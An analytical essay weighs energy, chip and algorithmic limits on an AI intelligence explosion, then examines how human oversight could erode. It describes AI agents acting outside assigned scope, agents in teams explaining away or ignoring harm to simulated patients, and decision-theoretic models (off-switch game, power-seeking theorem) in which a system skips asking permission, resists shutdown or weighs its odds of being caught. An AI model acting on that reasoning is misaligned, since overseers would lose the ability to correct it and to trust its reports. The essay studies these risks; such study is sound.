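Physics limits how capable machines can become, but the evidence suggests that the limit is far above human ability. The brain's energy use supports this without relying on uncertain estimates for software. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could power 50 million brains. If machines as capable as experts were a thousand times less efficient than brains, the same data centre could still run 50,000 of them day and night. *From AGI to ASI* sets the bar for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Physics seems to allow enough machines for that, even if no single machine is smarter than a person, though they would also have to work together well.

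*From AGI to ASI* likewise considers it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if "AI" includes large groups of AI systems. It also warns that the known limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Someone can accept all this and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* predicts that AI will surpass human thinking and improve its own algorithms, but argues that shortages of energy and data will prevent the extremely rapid progress that others expect. This energy objection depends on how quickly people can build power stations and connect them to data centres, rather than on Landauer's limit.

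## Electricity supply as a brake in practice

AI uses less than 1 percent of the world's electricity, but the companies building data centres can't get more as fast as they want. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres' share was about 1.7 percent. It should reach about 3 percent by 2030.

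Only some of these data centres run AI. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for data centres as a whole. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) expects use at AI-focused sites to triple by 2030 and use at conventional ones to grow by 40 percent. Combined with the IEA's totals, those growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025, roughly a third of all data-centre use, and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, slightly more than half. On that estimate, AI used about 0.6 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, at least double the share Forethought assumed for early that year.

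The world as a whole has enough electricity for the growth of data centres. The IEA expects total consumption to grow by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, while data centres need only 465 TWh more over five years. Delivering so much power to a single site is harder. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, but a large AI site can draw more than 100. According to IEA figures, the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as two million households, which is about two gigawatts. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

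### What takes the longest to build

A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but power stations and transmission lines usually take longer. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, and says the delays last years. The chip industry has two more bottlenecks, memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

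These delays have already affected forecasts. In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. A year later it had raised the figure by only 5 TWh, despite an enormous rise in investment, because shortages of equipment and grid connections had made faster growth less likely. It thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it now projects, since suppliers are investing to remove these shortages.

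Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas power stations next to their data centres. The planned projects total 47 gigawatts, but satellite images show that land clearing or construction has started at only about a fifth of them. A site that relies on its own gas power needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses to keep the supply reliable. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, so a developer may wait as long for a turbine as for a grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. For comparison, 510 TWh a year is an average of 58 gigawatts.

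Lists of proposed projects are a poor guide to what companies will build. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

Money could also run short. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. The companies can't pay for all of it themselves, so construction now depends partly on whether investors expect AI to be profitable. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year and thinks a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. If investors lost confidence, new projects could stop quickly, but existing data centres could keep running.

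Local opposition over electricity prices and the environment is growing too, and developers can't easily avoid it by building somewhere remote. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. The IEA says data centres don't always raise electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, they can lower prices by spreading its fixed costs over more customers. Grid operators could also connect data centres sooner if the owners agreed to use less power when supply is tight.

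### Power without enough chips

China, by contrast, is short of chips rather than electricity. Its enormous expansion of electricity supply is its one advantage over the United States in AI, according to *In the AI race with the US* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could remove, and from that calculated that the computers inside could use up to 286 megawatts. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about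 14 times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Most of the chips at Horinger are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, each of which does about three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips each do about two and a half times the work of an H100. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, partly because of American export controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

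Electricity therefore limits AI only where there are chips to use it. A power shortage in the United States would limit AI more than one in China, because American companies have the chips.

### What fixed power would do to the software loop

Construction as slow as the IEA expects would not delay AI by much if software keeps improving quickly. If AI's electricity use kept growing by 50 percent a year, it would reach 7.6 times its 2025 level by 2030. The IEA expects it to triple, which falls short of that by a factor of 2.5. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, it would make up for that shortfall in about six months.

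Even if AI's electricity supply stopped growing, a sixfold yearly efficiency gain would still multiply effective compute by 36 in two years. The true rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a gain of about threefold a year up to 2023. For 2023 to 2025, it calculates that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Sixfold is moderate by comparison. The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year because of better software and chips. Total energy use keeps rising because more people use AI, and because an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

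Kaplan, who has access to data that outsiders don't, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

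A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs surprisingly little electricity. Chips in early 2025 could perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule. If a real run achieves only a tenth of that, it uses about 28 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than a one-gigawatt site uses in a day. Spread over three months, that averages 13 megawatts, which a traditional data centre could supply. The estimate is rough, but even if it is several times too low, one existing AI site could easily power the run.

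A limit on new power supplies would therefore restrict how many experiments companies could run, how many AI researchers they could employ and how many customers they could serve, but it would not stop them from training models like these. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the point about algorithms, because researchers need compute to find better ones.

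The leading companies could also get more compute without new power stations. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so they could rent or buy a larger share. They could also move chips from serving customers to research, at the cost of some revenue.

For a software explosion, the energy objection amounts to saying that a shortage of chips for experiments would limit progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast after 15 to 21 months, which is less time than it takes to build a data centre. Nobody could add much power in that time, so the objection depends on whether research on a fixed stock of chips would be less productive than it was when the stock was growing.

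### Whether better algorithms need growing scale

If some of the progress credited to better algorithms came from more chips, a power limit would slow software progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for this.

Language models became an estimated 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, researchers took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and the combined gain from all the changes they tested was less than tenfold.

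They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the advantage would be about 350-fold. Correcting a rule that Kaplan and others proposed in 2020 for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text gave another gain of nearly fourfold. This gain is also larger at large scale.

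All the improvements together explain a gain of about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The two changes that work better at large scale account for more than 10 of those doublings, or 88 percent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including energy limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

This doesn't mean that 88 percent of progress would disappear if the power supply stopped growing, because the transformer would have been a big improvement even on the computers of 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses somewhat different figures from the same research to estimate what would have happened if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Fixed computing power would have roughly halved the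 pace, although nearly all of the remaining gain would have come from the transformer.

If efficiency now rises sixfold a year, and power and chips stay fixed, effective compute would grow by these factors:

| Time | Pace unaffected | Pace halved | Only 12 percent of doublings remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 216 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 7,776 | 88 | 2.9 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic about progress, because it assumes that nobody finds another advance like the transformer architecture. The middle column seems more likely. If about half of past algorithmic progress depended on growing computing power, then r, the returns to research effort, would be about half as high with a fixed supply of computing power. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.6–1.0, so even in this case the software self-improvement loop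 would probably fade instead of exploding.

A power limit could therefore prevent a software explosion, but this conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the extrapolation extends to training runs roughly a million times larger than the smallest ones used to fit the trend. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of published models, looked for improvements that grow with scale and found their effect negligible.

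Forethought nevertheless thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much efficiency gains depend on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a twofold gain at any size. Other researchers have found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that increase with scale. Reinforcement learning also seems to work badly on small models, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. But nobody has measured how the benefits of reinforcement learning change with scale.

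The same findings could also make an explosion more likely. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithms possible, a software loop that starts on today's huge data centres might find improvements that nobody could have found or used in 2017. Past progress could then either overstate or understate future progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that restricting hardware would probably not halt progress, but could affect the breakthroughs that depend on computing power, which are often the largest.

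Kaplan's disclosure is some evidence against the strongest version of the scale argument. If Anthropic could advance the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations, recent progress can't have depended entirely on ever larger runs. It may still have depended on running more experiments, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed.

### How soon each loop would reach a limit

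The three feedback loops need very different amounts of electricity. The software loop can run on the power that existing data centres use, although a power limit may gradually weaken it.

The chip technology loop doesn't need more electricity either, because companies can replace old chips with more efficient ones. Even if AI doubled efficiency every year, it would take seven or eight years to use up the 200-fold gain still possible with the current kind of technology. But older buildings may need new wiring and cooling before the new chips can be installed, because AI servers are drawing more power in the same space. The IEA expects their power density to rise another fourfold by 2027, after an 11-fold rise between 2020 and 2025. A rack the size of a refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

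The chip production loop would be the first to reach a limit, because twice as many chips of the same kind need twice as much electricity. If AI's electricity use doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would grow by about 1,400 TWh in 2029 alone, which is more than the world's electricity supply now grows in a year. For the loop to continue, AI and robots would have to build power stations and grids much faster than people do. Sunlight could supply far more energy than this, but someone would first have to build the solar panels.

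In one of Anthropic's three scenarios for the future, AI progress stalls, possibly because chip factories or the grid can't expand fast enough, or because a sudden shock cuts the supply of computing power or electricity. Such a shock would do more than limit growth, because it could shut down data centres already in use. Cunningham and colleagues also name power and capital as possible constraints on future computing.

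Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. This is weak evidence about whether energy limits could cause a stall, since the supply of chips and electricity for AI was growing the whole time. A stall would give governments and societies more time to adapt than either of Anthropic's other scenarios, but existing AI systems would remain.

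## How people can lose their say without any machine resisting them

The argument's next premise is that people will lose the ability to check and correct AI systems if neither diminishing returns nor a power shortage stops the self-improvement loop early. This could happen even if every system followed its instructions, because consulting people might become too slow to be worthwhile. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them.

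Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the companies' intentions lead directly to a loss of human control. OpenAI and Anthropic want to hand over as much of their research as possible to AI, and they won't have enough human attention to watch all the agents they hope to run. The title goes further than the evidence, since the companies plan to automate research, not to lose control, and both acknowledge the risks. But the plan could still reduce human oversight.

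### From writing the work to reading summaries of it

A person's part in the work can shrink in stages, from writing it, to reviewing all of it, to checking a sample, to reading AI-written summaries. At each stage the person depends more on AI to find out what happened.

An engineer who writes a program knows why each part is there. If an AI writes it instead, an engineer who reviews the whole program can usually work out the reasons, but may never see the alternatives that the AI tried and dropped. By May 2026, some of Anthropic's staff had already moved from writing code to reviewing it, and one had not written any code for about five months.

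Reviewing a random sample of changes works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Suppose reviewers read one change in eight. If the same fault occurs in 20 changes, they have a 93 percent chance of reading at least one of those changes. If it occurs in only one change, the chance is 12.5 percent. They also have to recognise the fault.

Anthropic already monitors its own agents by a kind of sampling. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company published, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Starting with the most urgent cases is sensible, but people will rarely hear about a serious case that the software ranks too low. A separate system checks actions before agents take them. In August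 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 actions.

Piper describes a possible last stage in which hundreds of thousands of AI agents do a laboratory's research, and the head of research receives an AI-written report on the next generation of models before finishing the previous report. The head can still give orders, but knows only what the AI included in its reports. Omissions need not be dishonest, since a one-page summary of a hundred experiments has to leave out nearly everything, but the reader can't tell from the summary whether the missing parts mattered.

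Anthropic has not reached that point. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the research and development work the company measured in August, but none of that work ran entirely without people.

### When people can't read fast enough

Suppose a team of engineers writes 100 pages of code a week and reads every page before using it. If AI raises each engineer's output eightfold but doesn't change how fast they read, the team will produce 800 pages a week and still be able to read only 100.

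The engineers could read more if they stopped writing. If reading used to take a quarter of their week and now takes all of it, they can read 400 pages, or half the code. But they will then have no more hours to add, so when output doubles again, they will be able to read only a quarter of the code.

Human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and many code changes got a skim instead of a close reading, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. In March 2026 Anthropic released an automated code reviewer, which it uses on nearly every change to its own code. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 percent, although a person still has to approve each change.

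The automated reviewer therefore seems to improve on what busy people were managing. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the tool would still have missed the other two thirds.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar case at another software company, drawn from a study by He and colleagues. The mid-sized business publicly set out to double its output with AI, and did. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review. The company accepted and later reversed changes at about the same rates as before, which suggests that quality did not collapse. However, people reverse changes only when they notice a fault, so the steady rate is weaker evidence about hidden faults.

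Even if quality holds up, people may understand less of what their organisation is doing. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes an Anthropic employee named Cat who set out to fix a reported problem and learned from her Claude that a colleague's Claude had already fixed it. The colleague had scheduled his to look for feedback that nobody had answered within 24 hours. Nothing went wrong, but Cat didn't know about the fix until after it was made.

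Another Anthropic employee observed that asking a colleague for help with a script used to create some mutual awareness, which disappears when everyone asks Claude instead. A third described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual impressions from one company, but counting bugs would not reveal this kind of loss.

### The rising price of waiting for approval

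A company could go back to reading everything if it slowed down, but its competitors might not slow down with it. Suppose AI needs four weeks for one round of improvement, and a careful company spends another week reviewing the result. It completes about 10 rounds a year, while a competitor that skips the review completes 13. If AI gets faster and needs only one week per round, the careful company completes 26 rounds and its competitor 52. The review still takes a week, but it now reduces the company's pace by half instead of a fifth.

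People are therefore most tempted to skip review when progress is fastest. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that this is when caution matters most, because the most extreme risks would be emerging. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike losing oversight.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here, each company gains by reviewing less, although all of them might prefer that everyone review carefully.

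Many people at the companies agree that they face this pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pachocki of OpenAI. The statement, which Clark reproduced on his website, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

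The signatories have felt the competitive pressure themselves, but they also have a reason to present it as irresistible. Anthropic concedes that one company could pause immediately, though it thinks the main effect would be to put a different company in the lead. Competition can also encourage some care, because a company that releases faulty software may lose customers. That gives it a reason to look for faults that customers would soon notice, but much less reason to pay for checks against rare or delayed harm.

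### Losing the skill to judge

People can oversee only what they understand well enough to question. Anthropic says its staff normally acquire that understanding in stages. Newcomers carry out tasks that others specify, experienced staff work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. If Claude does the newcomers' tasks, fewer people will get the practice that leads to good judgement.

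Today's experts could fall behind too. Piper quotes Pachocki as writing, "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret." Good access to information doesn't solve this by itself. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published assessment of its pace could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

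None of this measures a decline in skill, so the loss of expertise remains mostly a prediction. The loss could be hard to detect, because someone who relies on AI may produce excellent work until the AI makes a mistake. It would also make oversight harder to regain, because a company that has stopped reviewing can slow down and resume reviewing only while it still employs people who know how.

### Progress between meetings

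Some decisions belong to company boards, regulators and parliaments, which work to fixed timetables. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner than the constitution allows. If AI research went ten times as fast, a board that meets every three months would face two and a half years of progress at each meeting, measured at today's pace, and a legislature elected every two years would face 20 years of progress between elections.

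Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and so that governments must prepare for it. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and some physical safeguards are also slow. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

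Governments may not know that they have a decision to make. Companies use their new models internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use for AI research or don't specify what companies must report.

An institution can avoid meeting about every decision by setting rules beforehand, giving someone emergency powers, or using AI to speed up its own work. But rules work best in situations that somebody foresaw, and a government that uses AI to keep up must also be able to check that AI.

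### When AI checks the work of AI

If people can't read everything, they can have AI systems check one another. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of this kind an unsolved problem. One experiment shows how it can fail even when every system is cooperative.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

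No program could achieve both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients. The test therefore measured how the agents balanced patients' lives against costs. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the programming among the other eight.

With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two less capable models. More capable models don't always have a larger gap, though. On a task to build a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for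 the others.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when other people are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it harmed patients. Those that did discover the harm were less likely to try to fix it, and some explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation fit the news recommender much less well.

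The agents were not resisting anyone. Developers train them to stick to their assignments, and an agent that makes changes outside its assignment can be dangerous too. But when every agent does only its own part of the job, there may be nobody looking after the whole job.

Adding a group chat or reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety faults. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program. Even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news recommender.

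All the models came from Anthropic, and none of the tasks involved running an AI laboratory, so the results may not carry over to automated research. But they undermine the assumption that a team of AI systems will be as careful as its members are alone. Adding AI reviewers may not make up for having fewer human ones unless somebody is clearly responsible for the work as a whole.

Any checker, human or AI, also needs to see what the agents are doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted outside their assigned scope during a test, and Chan and colleagues cite the incident as a warning about weak oversight.

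### How delegation can keep real control

People often give up direct involvement without losing control. The head of a large organisation reads almost nothing that its staff write, and an airline pilot lets the autopilot do much of the flying. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI research tools as no more remarkable than spreadsheets, or than the programming languages that replaced machine code. In the Associated Press's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun notes that researchers have for years used older models to help build newer ones.

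People can control work without reading all of it, but in familiar cases they can still check the result. Programmers kept control of their programs when they stopped writing machine code, because the software that translates their code follows fixed rules and they can test what it produces. A pilot chooses the destination, can check the aircraft's course on separate instruments, and can switch the autopilot off. A manager who distrusts a report can ask someone else or inspect the accounts.

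Delegating research to AI could work in the same way, but is a harder case because the agents decide how to reach a goal, and much of the information about their work comes from other AI systems. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating any incident afterwards. To keep control, people would need some evidence at each stage that doesn't depend on reports from the systems they are checking. They would also need time to consider that evidence and the authority to stop the work.

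Some of this is under way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee AI agents, and the company plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its own risk assessors have.

A high rate of human approval could mean either that the AI's work is excellent or that nobody is reading it. A company could find out which by planting known faults in the work and counting how many its reviewers catch. It would also have to keep those reviewers in practice. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators so that they can take over when the autopilot fails, and AI researchers might similarly have to do some of their work without AI, even though it would take longer.

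## Why a capable system might avoid asking its makers

People could also lose their say if an AI system avoids asking for permission they might refuse. The argument that capable systems would tend to do this began as philosophy, and researchers later built mathematical models of it. Evidence from real AI models is more recent and harder to interpret.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

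Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, try to avoid damage to themselves, and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. He allowed for a few exceptions that would try to change their own goals.

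In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could therefore be brilliant at planning and have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals training is likely to produce. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

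The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- Staying in operation, because a system can usually do more for its goal if it is still running.
- Keeping its final goal, because a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one.
- Becoming more intelligent, because better decisions make success more likely.
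- Improving technology, because it gets more out of the same materials.
- Acquiring resources, because matter, energy and computers are useful for nearly everything.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, for example, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Asking for permission puts several of these goals at risk, because the system's makers might switch it off, retrain it or take away its computers. A system can still have stronger reasons to accept that risk. An agent that needs partners, for example, might let them inspect and even change its goals so that they can trust it.

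A system can cooperate with people only because doing so serves its goal. Bostrom's pi-calculating system would work with people until destroying them would produce more digits. Good behaviour while people are in control is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would behave later.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot deciding whether to ask the person in charge before it acts. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Its goal is whatever she wants, but it isn't sure that the action would benefit her.

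Suppose the action is worth +10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot thinks it is good with probability p. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If she always judges correctly, she allows every good action and blocks every bad one, so asking is worth 10p. That is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, and it is more than both unless p is 0 or 1. The robot benefits from a working off switch because her decision gives it information it didn't have.

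Now suppose she judges correctly only 90 percent of the time. She allows 90 percent of good actions and 10 percent of bad ones, so asking is worth:

0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1

Asking now beats acting only if p is below 0.9. With these symmetrical payoffs, the threshold always equals the person's reliability. A robot therefore gains nothing by asking if it is more confident in its own judgment than in the person's.

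Waiting for an answer may also have a cost:

| Robot's confidence, p | Act at once | Ask | Ask, if waiting costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

A penalty of 2 for waiting lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. At a penalty of 4, asking is never the best choice, because the robot does at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. If faster research increases the penalty for each hour of waiting, even a well-meaning system will have less reason to ask.

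Skipping the question can be better for the person. If the robot is right to be 95 percent sure, acting at once is worth 9 to her and asking only 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. If it believes that p is 0.95 but the true figure is 0.6, acting is worth only 2 and asking is worth 5. From the outside, this robot looks just like one whose confidence is justified.

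High stakes make asking much more attractive. If a bad action does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, the robot should ask unless it is about 99.9 percent sure the action is not bad. A system that shared people's values and judged its own confidence well would therefore almost always ask before doing anything that might be catastrophic.

A misaligned system has no reason to ask people whether an outcome is worth pursuing if the outcome's value to the system doesn't depend on what they think. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 to the system, and it expects people to allow it 30 percent of the time. Asking has an expected value of 3, while acting without asking has a value of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot that treats a person's decision as a random event. The decision gives the robot no information about the value of its action, so asking is never better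 than the best of its other options.

Monitoring can still make such a misaligned system ask, but only if the system expects to be caught when it acts without approval. If getting caught were as bad for it as a refusal, it would ask whenever its chance of approval was higher than its chance of getting away with not asking. With a 30 percent chance of approval, it would ask only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 70 percent.

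The original game makes assumptions about the robot's beliefs and about human error, for instance that people mostly err when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn her wishes from that source and then decide for itself.

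### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

A corrigible system accepts correction, including being switched off. Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, tried to adjust a system's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

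Suppose a system expects to score 10 points by finishing its task. If shutdown scores 0, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch. If shutdown scores 12, it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening people into pressing the switch. It has neither incentive only if shutdown scores exactly 10, and that score has to change whenever the score it expects from the task changes. Even then, the system has no reason to repair a broken switch or to build one into a successor.

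In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what people want has a positive reason to keep its off switch, which is better than being indifferent to it. But that reason weakens as the robot learns. By the time the robot is certain, the benefit of asking has fallen to zero if the person judges perfectly, and below zero if she makes mistakes. A self-improving system might become more certain with every generation, while the people supervising it stayed about as reliable as before.

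Designers can't solve this by making a system permanently unsure of what people want, because that would make it much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

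The off-switch game depends on a specific set of payoffs. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what would be best for an agent across many possible goals. It uses Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

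They define the power of a state s as:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the state itself, and V(s) is the most reward that an agent starting there could expect to collect. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The average covers many reward functions, so a powerful state is one from which an agent could do well at many goals. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

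The theorem about shutdown rests on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or move to one of three other states and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown. With 99 other states, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the assignments.

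Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments with certain symmetries. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being caught immediately by a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual scoring system. The result doesn't require the agent to have a human instinct. Turner and colleagues infer that if such an agent misbehaved, people might be unable to deactivate it.

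The proof also has important limits:

- It covers finite worlds in which the agent can see the current state, whereas in most real tasks an agent sees only part of what is going on.
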